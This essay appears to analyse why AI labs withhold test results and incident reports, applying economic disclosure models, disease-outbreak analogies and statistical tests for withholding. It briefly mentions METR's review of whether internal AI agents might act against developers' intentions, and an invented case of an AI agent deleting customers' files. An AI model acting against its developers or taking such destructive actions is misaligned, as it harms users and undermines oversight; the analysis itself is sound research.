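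Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a longer explanation from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show others how to go faster and so worsen the risks that concern METR. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

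This is a plausible reason for hiding how the company got faster. It is a poor reason for the vague wording in August, because "roughly 2" would have given competitors no more of a road map than "not yet 2". (When silence pays is a separate question from whether the stated reason is sincere.)

Forecasters should be careful about guessing what the redacted evidence contains. According to thezvi, METR implies that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR had also seen this evidence when it settled on a factor of about 2, so a forecaster who raises that estimate because of the redactions would be counting it twice.

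Some outside reviews are less heavily redacted. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions, and its findings would help a competitor much less than details of how to speed up research.

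### Early results for 2026

AI Digest's 2026 survey can't be fully scored until the year is over, but some individual forecasts already look too low. According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. METR's estimate of about 2 is well above Greenblatt's range, though METR said a figure as low as 1.3 would not surprise it. The comparison is loose because "speed-up" can refer to the work of individual researchers, the company's research as a whole or the improvement in its models.

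Forecasters may have underestimated revenue growth again. Todd calculated an annualised rate of eightfold for the first part of 2026. Anyone who had raised their forecast from threefold to 4.7-fold growth in response to the 2025 survey would still have started 2026 with too low a forecast.

Anthropic's published figures for its own acceleration also rose quickly in the autumn. The September model report for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5, the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's assessment gave 1.9. The first figure is a minimum, and the third is higher than the second because METR added unreleased models, so the three figures are not good evidence that acceleration itself grew by a quarter in about six weeks.

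Forecasting questions about the best AI model need to specify whether unreleased models count. If they do, the outcome may depend on results that only the developer and a few outside reviewers have seen. If they don't, public data is enough to resolve the question, but a developer can change the answer to a year-end question by releasing a model in December instead of January.

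## When does it pay a reporter to withhold information?

An AI lab benefits from withholding information if outsiders can't tell whether it has anything to hide, or if it expects to lose more by reporting than by keeping quiet. Economists studied both situations among sellers, company managers and governments long before AI labs faced them. Their models show how a change in incentives can alter the published data even if the technology stays the same.

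### Why silence should not pay

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can stay silent about the number of apples in a box, but he can't lie. If a box held three apples, he could say "at least three" and charge more for it, so buyers conclude that a box he says nothing about is empty. They also take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore does best by giving the true number, even if he has no competitors.

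In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can omit some of the data about his product but can't falsify any of it.

The argument also works for AI labs, at least in theory. Suppose the quality of each lab's model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and outsiders judge a silent lab by the average quality of all silent labs. If only labs above 0.8 publish their results, the silent ones average 0.4. Every lab between 0.4 and 0.8 then gains by publishing, which lowers the average for silent labs to 0.2. Labs between 0.2 and 0.4 publish next, and so on until only the worst lab has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling.

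It depends on several premises that often fail for AI labs:

| Premise | What happens with AI labs |
|---|---|
| Outsiders know that the lab has the information | They rarely know which tests a lab ran or which incidents it noticed |
| Outsiders can check what the lab discloses | Few people can test an unreleased model or read a lab's logs |
| Disclosure costs nothing | It can bring lawsuits, lose customers or help competitors |
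| The lab wants to look as good as possible | A high score on a hacking test may impress customers but worry regulators |
| Outsiders assume the worst about silence | An incident database shows a silent lab as having no incidents |

The last failure occurs when someone ranks labs by their recorded incidents. This rewards a lab for saying nothing, whereas Grossman's buyers punish a seller for it. A lab that reports ten incidents looks worse than one that had fifty and reported none.

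Milgrom acknowledges that his main model assumes buyers can tell when the salesman is hiding something. He suggests relaxing this assumption by letting the number of pieces of data vary, with buyers unable to check that number.

### When outsiders can't tell whether a lab knows

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the mathematics, which also applies to AI labs and their test results.

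Quality is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each lab has a probability *q* of knowing its model's quality, for example because it ran the right test. A lab that doesn't know can't prove that it doesn't know. Labs that do know publish any result above a cutoff *t* and hide the rest.

The silent labs are then a mixture. A share 1 − *q* of all labs know nothing, and their average quality is 1/2. A further share *qt* know their result but hide it, and their average quality is *t*/2. Outsiders can't separate the two groups, so they judge every silent lab by the combined average:

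**estimate for a silent lab = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]**

A lab exactly at the cutoff must gain nothing either way, so this estimate has to equal *t*. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

**qt²/2 + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0**

Solving for the cutoff gives *t* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)). If every lab knows its result, *q* is 1 and the cutoff is 0, so every lab discloses, as in Grossman's model. If some labs don't know their results, a lab with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

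| | 50% of labs know | 90% know | 99% know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.414 | 0.240 | 0.091 |
| Average published result | 0.707 | 0.620 | 0.545 |
| True average quality | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Labs that publish | 29% | 68% | 90% |
| Labs that withhold | 21% | 22% | 9% |
| Labs that don't know | 50% | 10% | 1% |

Suppose testing becomes cheaper and the share of labs that know their results rises from 50% to 90%. The average published result falls 12%, from 0.707 to 0.620, even though no model has become worse. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the published results would predict a further decline. If models were improving at the same time, the trend would understate their progress.

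A forecaster who trusted this model could correct the average by assigning each silent lab the cutoff value, which is both the silent labs' average quality and the lowest result that any lab would publish. When half the labs know, this recovers the true average: 29.3% × 0.707 + 70.7% × 0.414 = 0.5. But there are only a few frontier labs, so the lowest published score will usually be well above the cutoff, and using it in place of the cutoff will make the corrected average too high.

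In this model, progress that everyone can see does not make labs more open. Smith proves that if quality follows a bell curve, the chance of disclosure doesn't depend on the curve's average or spread. When outsiders expect better AI models, they also expect more from silent labs, and the quality cutoff for disclosure rises by the same amount. If more labs start publishing a certain test, it is more likely because more of them ran it or publishing had fewer downsides than because of visible progress.

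### Publishing only the best results

A lab can choose which results to emphasise even when everyone knows it is well informed. Milgrom also shows that when a buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman may report only his most favourable ones.

If a lab runs ten tests, each equally likely to give any score from 0 to 1, and announces only the best three, those three will average 0.82. If it then runs twenty tests on a new model that is no better, the best three will average 0.90. Milgrom's buyers would not be fooled, because they know how many pieces of data the salesman has and assume that the missing ones are no better than the worst one he reported. Readers of a lab's announcement could make the same adjustment only if the lab listed every test it ran.

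### When disclosure is costly

Verrecchia (1983) found another reason to stay silent, and Smith derives it too. Every lab knows its result, and outsiders know this, but publishing has a cost *c*. A lab publishes only if its result exceeds what outsiders would assume about a silent lab by at least *c*. If labs withhold results below a cutoff *T*, the withheld results average *T*/2. At the cutoff, *T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

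At a cost of 0.1, labs publish results above 0.2, which average 0.6. If the cost doubles to 0.2, they publish only results above 0.4, which average 0.7. The published average rises by a sixth even though the models have not improved. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes anything.

Publishing information can hurt a reporter by helping its competitors. Smith distinguishes news about a company's own advantages, which may discourage its competitors, from news about the whole market, which may encourage them. A lab may therefore lose little by publishing a score that shows how good its product is, but it could lose a lot by publishing evidence that a new training method works, because others can copy the method. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for removing evidence from METR's report.

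For dangerous abilities, publishing a higher score can also do a company more harm. Smith describes work by Wagenhofer (1990) in which good news makes an outsider more likely to act against the company, as a regulator might after seeing a high score on a hacking test. In some equilibria, the company publishes only moderate results, because bad ones would make it look weak and very good ones would provoke the regulator. The forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores in 2025 reasoned this way.

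Smith suggests using a cost-based explanation where managers clearly have the information, and Dye's model where investors can't be sure they do. A missing score on a famous benchmark therefore usually points to cost, since a lab that releases a major model has almost certainly run the test. Dye's model fits internal incidents and unusual safety tests better. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because a public list of the tests each lab ran would stop labs from implying they had no result, but would not lower the cost of publishing one.

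### Why compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

A lab required to publish whatever it finds can avoid that duty by not looking. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that firms learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about unfavourable results.

Dye's model gives a rough idea of how strong this effect could be. Suppose half of all labs test and disclosure is voluntary, so the cutoff is 0.414. Outsiders give a rating of 0.414 to a lab that hasn't tested. If the lab tests, it publishes a good result or hides a bad one, which raises its expected rating by 0.17, to 0.586.

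Now suppose labs must publish every result. A lab that publishes nothing then can't have tested, so outsiders rate its model at 0.5, the average for all models. A lab that tests also expects a rating of 0.5. Testing no longer improves its expected reputation, so any cost could deter it from testing. This argument leaves out the main benefit of testing, which is that the lab can fix the problems it finds. Labs that value this enough will test under either rule.

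Compulsory disclosure would also lower the published average from 0.707 to 0.5, because labs that still tested would publish bad results along with good ones. A forecaster would have to treat the new rule as a break in the series.

Polinsky and Shavell find that the effect on testing persists if firms are liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect, because consumers can expect compensation and have no reason to care about the risk.

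Compulsory disclosure can still be the better policy. Using an earlier model, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that the case for compulsory disclosure weakens if sellers know more than buyers even before investigating. AI labs seem to meet this condition, because their staff work with a model for months before outsiders see it.

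*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about AI, that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A law could avoid this by requiring developers to run the tests as well as disclose the results, but it would have to specify the tests in enough detail that developers couldn't comply by running easy versions.

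### When does it pay to report an incident?

Incidents differ from test scores because there is rarely any good news to publish. Leaving aside conscience and the value of warning others, a lab gains by reporting an incident if

**cost of reporting < chance of being found out × loss if found out**

The loss includes any penalty for silence, along with the lawsuits and lost trust that would follow.

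In an invented case, a lab's AI agent deletes several customers' files, and the customers blame a technical fault. Reporting the truth would cost the lab $4 million: $2 million in lawsuits, $1.5 million in lost business and $0.5 million in staff time. If the lab keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the cause comes out anyway and costs the lab $30 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore $3 million, which is less than the cost of reporting.

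| Change | Cost of reporting | Chance of being found out | Loss if found out | Expected loss from silence | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4m | 10% | $30m | $3m | No |
| Safe harbour against lawsuits | $2m | 10% | $30m | $3m | Yes |
| Anonymity that prevents lost business | $2.5m | 10% | $30m | $3m | Yes |
| Audits that double the chance of discovery | $4m | 20% | $30m | $6m | Yes |
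| An extra $5m fine for silence | $4m | 10% | $35m | $3.5m | No |

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports. Kolt and colleagues suggest modelling one for AI on those in environmental and financial regulation. A safe harbour that covered only government fines would not help the lab in this example, because its legal costs come from customers' lawsuits.

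Anonymity mainly protects a lab's reputation. Kolt and colleagues would hide the developer's name from competitors and outside experts but not from trusted government bodies. They warn that readers may still guess the name from the tests a report describes. Anonymity also offers little protection against lawsuits if the victims already know whose product they were using, and it prevents forecasters from calculating a lab's incidents per user.

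Audits raise the chance that a hidden incident is discovered, and the effect of a fine depends on that chance. If the chance is 10%, each extra $1 million in fines adds only $100,000 to the expected loss from staying silent. In the example, the fine for silence would have to rise by more than $10 million before it paid to report.

Under this rule, if reporting costs $4 million and the potential loss is $30 million, reporting pays only for incidents with more than a 13% chance of coming out. Official data would then consist largely of incidents that journalists had a fair chance of finding anyway, and would add least on the incidents that news-based databases are most likely to miss.

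The number of reports could also jump. Suppose new whistleblower protection raises the chance of discovery from 12% to 15% for one type of incident. Every lab with these costs would start reporting such incidents at once, and a forecaster might mistake the jump for a rise in failures.

### Where the simple rule can fail

Tougher penalties for withholding information can reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller who owes buyers damages if he is caught hiding what he knows about an asset's value. As the damages or the chance of being caught increases, the seller discloses less often.

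A plausible explanation is that damages work like insurance for buyers. Buyers can pay more for an asset from a silent seller because they may get some of the money back, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the government would not protect buyers this way, so the simple rule is probably a better guide to fines than to compensation.

Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that penalties can also reduce good news: companies make fewer positive disclosures if they risk lawsuits for hiding bad news. Silence becomes more reassuring, since a company with bad news would probably have disclosed it. They still conclude that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get more information out. But if a strict reporting law led labs to publish fewer good safety results, an average of the published results would make safety look worse than it was.

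Companies also disclose more bad news than these models predict. Smith cites a statistical study of managers' earnings forecasts in which voluntary disclosure models could not explain how often managers gave bad news. In most of the models, managers care only about today's share price, but in practice a manager may also want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit over late disclosure. The same motives could help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing incident reports in the autumn of 2026, when the law probably didn't require it.

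### What disease outbreaks show about sanctions and aid

Governments face a similar choice when they discover a disease outbreak. Health authorities in Guangdong reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases to Beijing in November 2002, but China didn't report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. The disease was SARS, which had spread to 30 countries by May.

Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, model this decision as a game between a country, its trading partners and the WHO:

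1. The country decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks.
2. If an outbreak happens, the country may or may not detect it.
3. If it detects the outbreak, it chooses whether to report it.
4. After a report, the WHO sends medical aid and trading partners impose sanctions to protect themselves.
5. The outbreak may grow into an epidemic, which is less likely if aid has arrived.

The country reports if

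**cost of sanctions ≤ reduction in the chance of an epidemic × cost of an epidemic**

If aid would cut the chance of an epidemic from 40% to 10%, and an epidemic would cost the country $3 billion, then aid is worth $0.9 billion. The country reports if it expects sanctions to cost no more than that. Sanctions can be severe. After Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned Peruvian food, and Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost in health and productivity.

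Trading partners may also restrict trade with a country that has reported nothing, in case it has missed or hidden an outbreak. Such sanctions encourage reporting because they make silence costly too. What matters is then the difference between the sanctions that follow a report and those that a silent country faces anyway. With invented figures and aid still worth $0.9 billion:

| Situation | Sanctions after a report | Sanctions if silent | Extra cost of reporting | Does the country report? |
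|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners punish only reports | $1.1bn | $0 | $1.1bn | No |
| Partners also restrict silent countries | $1.1bn | $0.3bn | $0.8bn | Yes |
| Better diagnostic tests | $1.3bn | $0.1bn | $1.2bn | No |

The bottom row illustrates one of their more surprising results, that a more accurate test can discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. Greater accuracy makes a reported outbreak more believable, so partners respond more harshly, and it makes partners less worried about countries that report nothing. A country that doesn't plan to report also has little reason to look for outbreaks. Malani and Laxminarayan stress that better tests can discourage reporting but don't always do so.

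Audits can help by restarting the unravelling process. If the WHO can reveal a country's true risk, safer countries will ask for an audit to escape the sanctions on silent countries. The remaining countries are then riskier on average and face tougher sanctions, so the safest of them ask for audits too. Under certain conditions, this continues until only the riskiest country has not asked for an audit.

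*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), the published version of the model, adds that informal sources of information are less likely than better tests to discourage disclosure. News coverage and users' posts play a similar role for AI and may expose an incident whether or not the lab reports it.

Some evidence from real outbreaks fits the theory. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied meningitis reports to the WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Vaccination requirements for pilgrims to Mecca began in 1988 and made a reported outbreak more costly for a country. They found that fewer countries reported cases afterwards, especially among those that had reported relatively few before. After a vaccine supply system was in place in 1996, reporting rose among countries that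 had previously reported no outbreaks.

Reporting moved in the predicted direction both times, which makes coincidence less likely. But the study compares periods, and other things changed between them. The vaccination requirements may have prevented some outbreaks, and the vaccine supply may have come with better laboratories. The findings are reasonable evidence that incentives affect official counts, but a forecaster can't use them to estimate how strongly AI labs would respond.

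### What an AI lab gains by reporting

Malani and Laxminarayan compare their model to companies reporting product defects. For an AI lab, the counterparts of trading partners are customers who leave and courts that award damages. The comparison is weaker for aid, which depends on the type of incident. Intelligence agencies may be able to help a lab recover if hackers steal its model, but the lab gets little in return for reporting that its chatbot encouraged a user to hurt himself. On this reasoning, labs should be more willing to report security breaches than harm to users.

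Insurers and large customers could penalize silence, as trading partners do. An insurer might charge more to a lab that has never reported an incident and refuses an audit, because a busy lab that reports no incidents probably isn't looking for them. This would also correct the mistake of treating a lack of reports as a clean record.

Reporting mostly benefits other people. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the organisation that shares an incident bears the downsides, while everyone can learn from it (quoted in Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues' collection of sources on incident reporting). *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) calls this a collective action problem, made worse because a developer can't trust its competitors to share their incidents.

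Suppose there are five labs. Reporting an incident costs a lab $4 million and saves each of the other four $1.5 million, because they can avoid the same failure. If every lab reports one incident, each gains $6 million from the others and pays $4 million, so each is $2 million better off. But whatever the others do, a lab can save $4 million by keeping quiet. If all five reason this way, none of them reports and each misses out on the $2 million.

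Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute information should receive it. Under this rule, a lab in the example gets nothing if it stays out and a net $2 million if it joins the other four. The scheme needs enough members, because a lab that joins only two others gains $3 million from their reports but pays $4 million for its own. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that developers commit in advance and pay a deposit, which they get back in stages if they take part in good faith. Judging good faith could be difficult, since a lab might submit trivial incidents to qualify and keep the serious ones to itself.

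In a 2023 survey of people in the field, quoted by Stein-Perlman and colleagues, 96% of 51 respondents agreed that developers of advanced AI should report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other. If labs still report few incidents, their incentives are a more likely explanation than doubts about the value of reporting.

### Why liability makes investigation risky

When a lab investigates an incident, it creates a written account of what went wrong, which people who sue the lab may be able to obtain. The detailed, honest account that engineers need is also the most useful evidence for a plaintiff's lawyer. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that the risk of such records being obtained in lawsuits is why companies have not shared incidents in the way he hoped when he founded the AI Incident Database.

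The legal risk has grown as courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, a verdict that could affect about 2,000 other pending lawsuits. Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, has settled a case over a teenager's suicide.

The deleted files example shows how this can discourage a lab from investigating. Suppose the lab suspects that its agent was to blame but hasn't checked. If it never checks, its expected loss is at most $3 million. If it investigates, the written record raises the chance of being found out from 10% to 25%. Staying silent would then cost $7.5 million on average, so the lab would report and pay $4 million. That leaves it at least $1 million worse off than if it hadn't investigated, unless the lessons are worth more than that. A safe harbour that cut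 the cost of reporting to $2 million would make investigating cheaper than not checking.

A lab that avoids investigating is not withholding information, so an auditor who compared its internal incident records with its public reports would find nothing missing.

Companies still need to learn from failures, so many collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws. These can serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as harm. He recommends that companies' lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. This could make products safer but give outsiders no more data. If companies agreed to publish a count of bug reports, a forecaster could learn more from it than from a formal incident series with almost no entries.

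McGregor bases his account on eight years of running the database and on talks with researchers and governments, and he doesn't estimate how many incidents companies withhold. His explanation is plausible, but forecasters can't yet derive a reporting probability from it.

Aviation has partly solved this problem by separating learning from punishment. Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote a proposal by Shrishak (2023) to do the same for near misses in AI. Reports would be voluntary, confidential and quick to file. A company that reported would receive proof that it had done so and limited immunity from fines, and a trusted third party rather than the regulator would run the database. Trout and colleagues combine compulsory disclosure of severe incidents with a voluntary, anonymised database for others at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on NASA's system for aviation.

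The split fits the reporting condition. A severe incident can cost a lab so much in lawsuits and lost customers that confidentiality alone won't persuade it to report. A near miss leaves no victim to sue, so a small reduction in the cost of reporting may be enough. Forecasters would have to keep the two series separate, because the voluntary one would also rise whenever more companies came to trust the system.

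*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a presentation at a NIST workshop, contrasts accidents with security incidents, in which the AI system is the target. Companies already cooperate on security, and sharing security data is commercially simpler because it is less likely to serve as evidence of a defective product. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents and to label the data clearly as such. If they do, official records of attacks on AI systems will fill up years before records of accidents, and a chart combining the two would make security look like the main danger from AI.

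## How can withholding be detected in the data?

A missing report can mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed what happened, or that someone noticed and kept quiet. Only the last is withholding, and public counts alone can't reveal it. Suppose three AI labs each report no incidents this year:

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Incidents that users describe online | 0 | 3 | 3 |
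| Incidents in the lab's own records | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Incidents the lab reports | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The users' posts would show that labs B and C had incidents, but only the internal records would show that lab C knew about them. A test for withholding therefore needs a second source of evidence, ideally one that shows what the reporter knew.

### Comparing overlapping lists

The overlap between two lists of incidents gives an estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 400, and 150 are in both. The first database contains 150 of the second's 400 incidents, or 37.5%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, then its 300 entries are 37.5% of a total of 800:

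**estimated total = (entries in list 1 × entries in list 2) / entries in both**

The databases have 550 different incidents between them, so a total of 800 would mean that 250 are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. With lists this long, chance adds little uncertainty, and the 95% interval for the total runs from about 730 to 870.

The bigger problem is the assumption that being in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. This assumption fails for the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, both collect news reports. For example, the press might cover 800 of 2,000 incidents. If one database picks up 300 of those 800 and the other independently picks up 400, about 150 will be in both. The formula then gives a total of about 800, which leaves out the 1,200 incidents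 the press didn't cover.

Even 800 is probably too high an estimate to expect from two such databases, because a famous incident is likely to enter both:

| | Prominent incidents | Obscure incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the news | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| In the first database | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| In the second database | 190 | 210 | 400 |
| In both | 171 | 42 | 213 |

The estimate is now 300 × 400 / 213, or 563, little more than a quarter of the true 2,000.

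Other errors make the estimate too high. If the analyst fails to match 30 of 150 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the overlap falls to 120 and the estimate rises from 800 to 1,000. The estimate is also too high when the sources define incidents differently. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X would give an enormous total, partly because the database excludes misbehaviour that harmed nobody.

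Overlapping lists can at best show that incidents are missing from the data, not whether a company hid them or failed to notice them. A test for withholding should compare the company's reports with the incidents it is known to have heard about. If hospitals told a software supplier about 40 reportable failures and the supplier passed 10 of them on to the regulator, it withheld 30. NHTSA took this approach when it asked Tesla to search its complaint and warranty records for unreported crashes. The comparison would still miss failures that no customer noticed.

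### Do publicised benchmarks exaggerate progress?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested whether models look more capable on the benchmarks that labs publicise than on others. They used a statistical model that puts AI models and benchmarks on a single scale:

**expected score = σ(α × (C − D))**

Here *C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used in a modified form at Anthropic, takes the same approach.

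The test had four steps:

1. The researchers classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had publicly reported a score on it at least once.
2. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be similarly difficult, and chose the 9 publicised and 10 other benchmarks with the most results.
3. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group. To put both estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both groups, and they repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.
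4. They split the benchmarks at random many times to see how large a difference would arise by chance.

Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, which would fit the faster rate of 0.69 units a year that they found after April 2024. At their main estimate of 0.55 units a year, the difference is 0.22 years of progress, or about two and a half months.

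The p-values averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the shared benchmark. Random splits therefore often produced differences as large as the real one. Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that labs were optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores strategically.

However, the test could have missed a large effect. If the differences from random splits follow a bell curve around zero, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted differences in both directions or only one. For the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. The ten best models in the data were within about 0.2 units of each other, so a bias large enough to change their ranking could easily have gone undetected.

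The classification may also have diluted the effect. A benchmark counted as publicised even if only one lab had ever reported a score on it, and the analysis averaged over models from all developers. The researchers also chose to collect data mainly on models not heavily optimised for a particular benchmark.

A significant result would also have been hard to interpret. Labs might publicise coding benchmarks because their customers want better coding, and their models might have become better at coding in general. The gap would then reflect a real difference in skills.

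For forecasting, it matters whether the bias is constant. If publicised benchmarks always overstated capability by 0.12 units, measured growth would still be correct. If the overstatement grew by 0.12 units every year, measured growth would be 0.67 units a year instead of 0.55, which is 22% too fast. A single average difference isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

The test checks published results for inflated scores, so it can't distinguish a hidden score from an evaluation that nobody ran. Comparing developers' scores with outsiders' scores for the same models would check for inflation more directly, but Reuel and colleagues found results from only one party for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

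### Missing reports near a threshold

Withholding can leave a visible gap when a rule has a precise threshold. Suppose companies must report crashes that cause at least $1,000 of damage, and an analyst compares their damage estimates with the eventual repair bills for the same crashes:

| Damage | Crashes, by repair bill | Crashes, by company estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $800–899 | 42 | 41 |
| $900–999 | 40 | 63 |
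| $1,000–1,099 | 39 | 17 |
| $1,100–1,199 | 38 | 38 |

The companies seem to have moved about 22 crashes from just above the threshold to just below it. Both columns cover the same 159 crashes, so the gap can't come from safer driving or unnoticed crashes. Honest mistakes would move some crashes up as well as down. The analyst could check whether companies just favour figures slightly below round numbers by looking for a similar gap at $2,000, where the rules don't change.

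Without repair bills, a forecaster would see only the reported crashes above $1,000. Unusually few crashes between $1,000 and $1,099 would still suggest withholding, but less strongly.

NHTSA's 2025 rule change can help strengthen the test. It exempted damage of up to $1,000 from reporting in many crashes where another vehicle hits an automated car, but not in crashes where the automated car strikes something. If companies understate damage to avoid reporting, reports of crashes with damage slightly above $1,000 should have fallen after June 2025 in the first group but not in the second. A general improvement in road safety should have reduced reports in both groups.

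The AI-specific laws offer few opportunities for such a test. California's thresholds for a catastrophe are so high that there will hopefully never be enough incidents near them to reveal a gap.

### When the incentives change

If incentives to report change while the number of real events stays the same, a change in the number of reports can reveal withholding. Laxminarayan and colleagues used two such changes to study meningitis reports from Africa. Vaccination rules for pilgrims to Mecca discouraged reporting, and a later vaccine supply system encouraged it.

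The researchers used measles reports from the same countries as a control. A general decline in health services should have reduced reporting of both diseases, whereas the two policies concerned only meningitis. The table shows how the yearly change in the share of countries reporting any cases differed from its earlier trend, in percentage points:

| Period | Meningitis | Measles | Meningitis relative to measles |
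|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination rules, 1989–1995 | −5.0 | −1.6 | −3.4 |
| Vaccine supply, 1997–2002 | +6.2 | −0.4 | +6.6 |

A fall of 5 percentage points means two or three more of the 54 countries stopped reporting each year. The first effect is only weakly significant after the comparison with measles, but the second is clearly significant.

Under the vaccination rules, meningitis reporting fell mainly in countries with few earlier cases, whose governments could more plausibly claim to have none. If the rules had reduced reports by preventing meningitis, reporting should also have fallen sharply in the countries with the most cases. Extra vaccines should also have prevented outbreaks after 1996, but more countries reported outbreaks then.

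The WHO also introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine supply, which could explain some of the later rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues expected better methods to help most in the 21 countries historically prone to meningitis, but the rise was larger elsewhere. They acknowledge that other, unobserved changes could still have affected the results.

The findings also don't prove that governments hid known cases, because a country that stopped looking for meningitis would produce the same data as one that found cases and didn't report them.

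The total number of reported cases did not fall significantly under the vaccination rules, probably because the countries that stopped reporting had few cases. So forecasts of total cases might have lost little accuracy, but forecasts of the number of affected countries could have been far off.

### What a clean test for AI would need

Australia's planned reporting duty could provide a similar test for AI incidents. Researchers could take the same companies and compare incidents that affect Australians with incidents that affect people in a country without such a law. If the companies released a more dangerous model, incidents should rise in both countries, but the new law would require companies to report only the Australian ones.

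The comparison would isolate the effect of the reporting duty only if nothing else changed in Australia at the same time. New safety standards that took effect with the duty could reduce the number of incidents and hide an improvement in reporting. Researchers would also need to use the same definition of an incident before and after the law, and they would need some measure of AI use in both countries.

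Detecting withholding also requires knowing when the company discovered each incident. A new law may lead companies to search their records more carefully, which would raise the number of reports even if they had never hidden anything. A company withheld an incident if it discovered it in 2026, before the duty to report began, but reported it only afterward, and not if it first discovered the incident after the duty began.

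The test could still miss a real effect if there are few reports. Suppose the law doubled expected Australian reports from 10 to 20 a year, while the comparison country stayed at 10. The difference would be statistically significant only about one time in five. Detecting a doubling 80% of the time would require nearly 60 reports a year in each country before the law. Few kinds of AI incident are that common in official data, so researchers might have to combine several years or countries.

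### Are people suspicious enough of silence?

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can know what the silent party knows. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver. The unravelling argument predicts that senders would disclose almost everything if receivers assumed the worst about silence.

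In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

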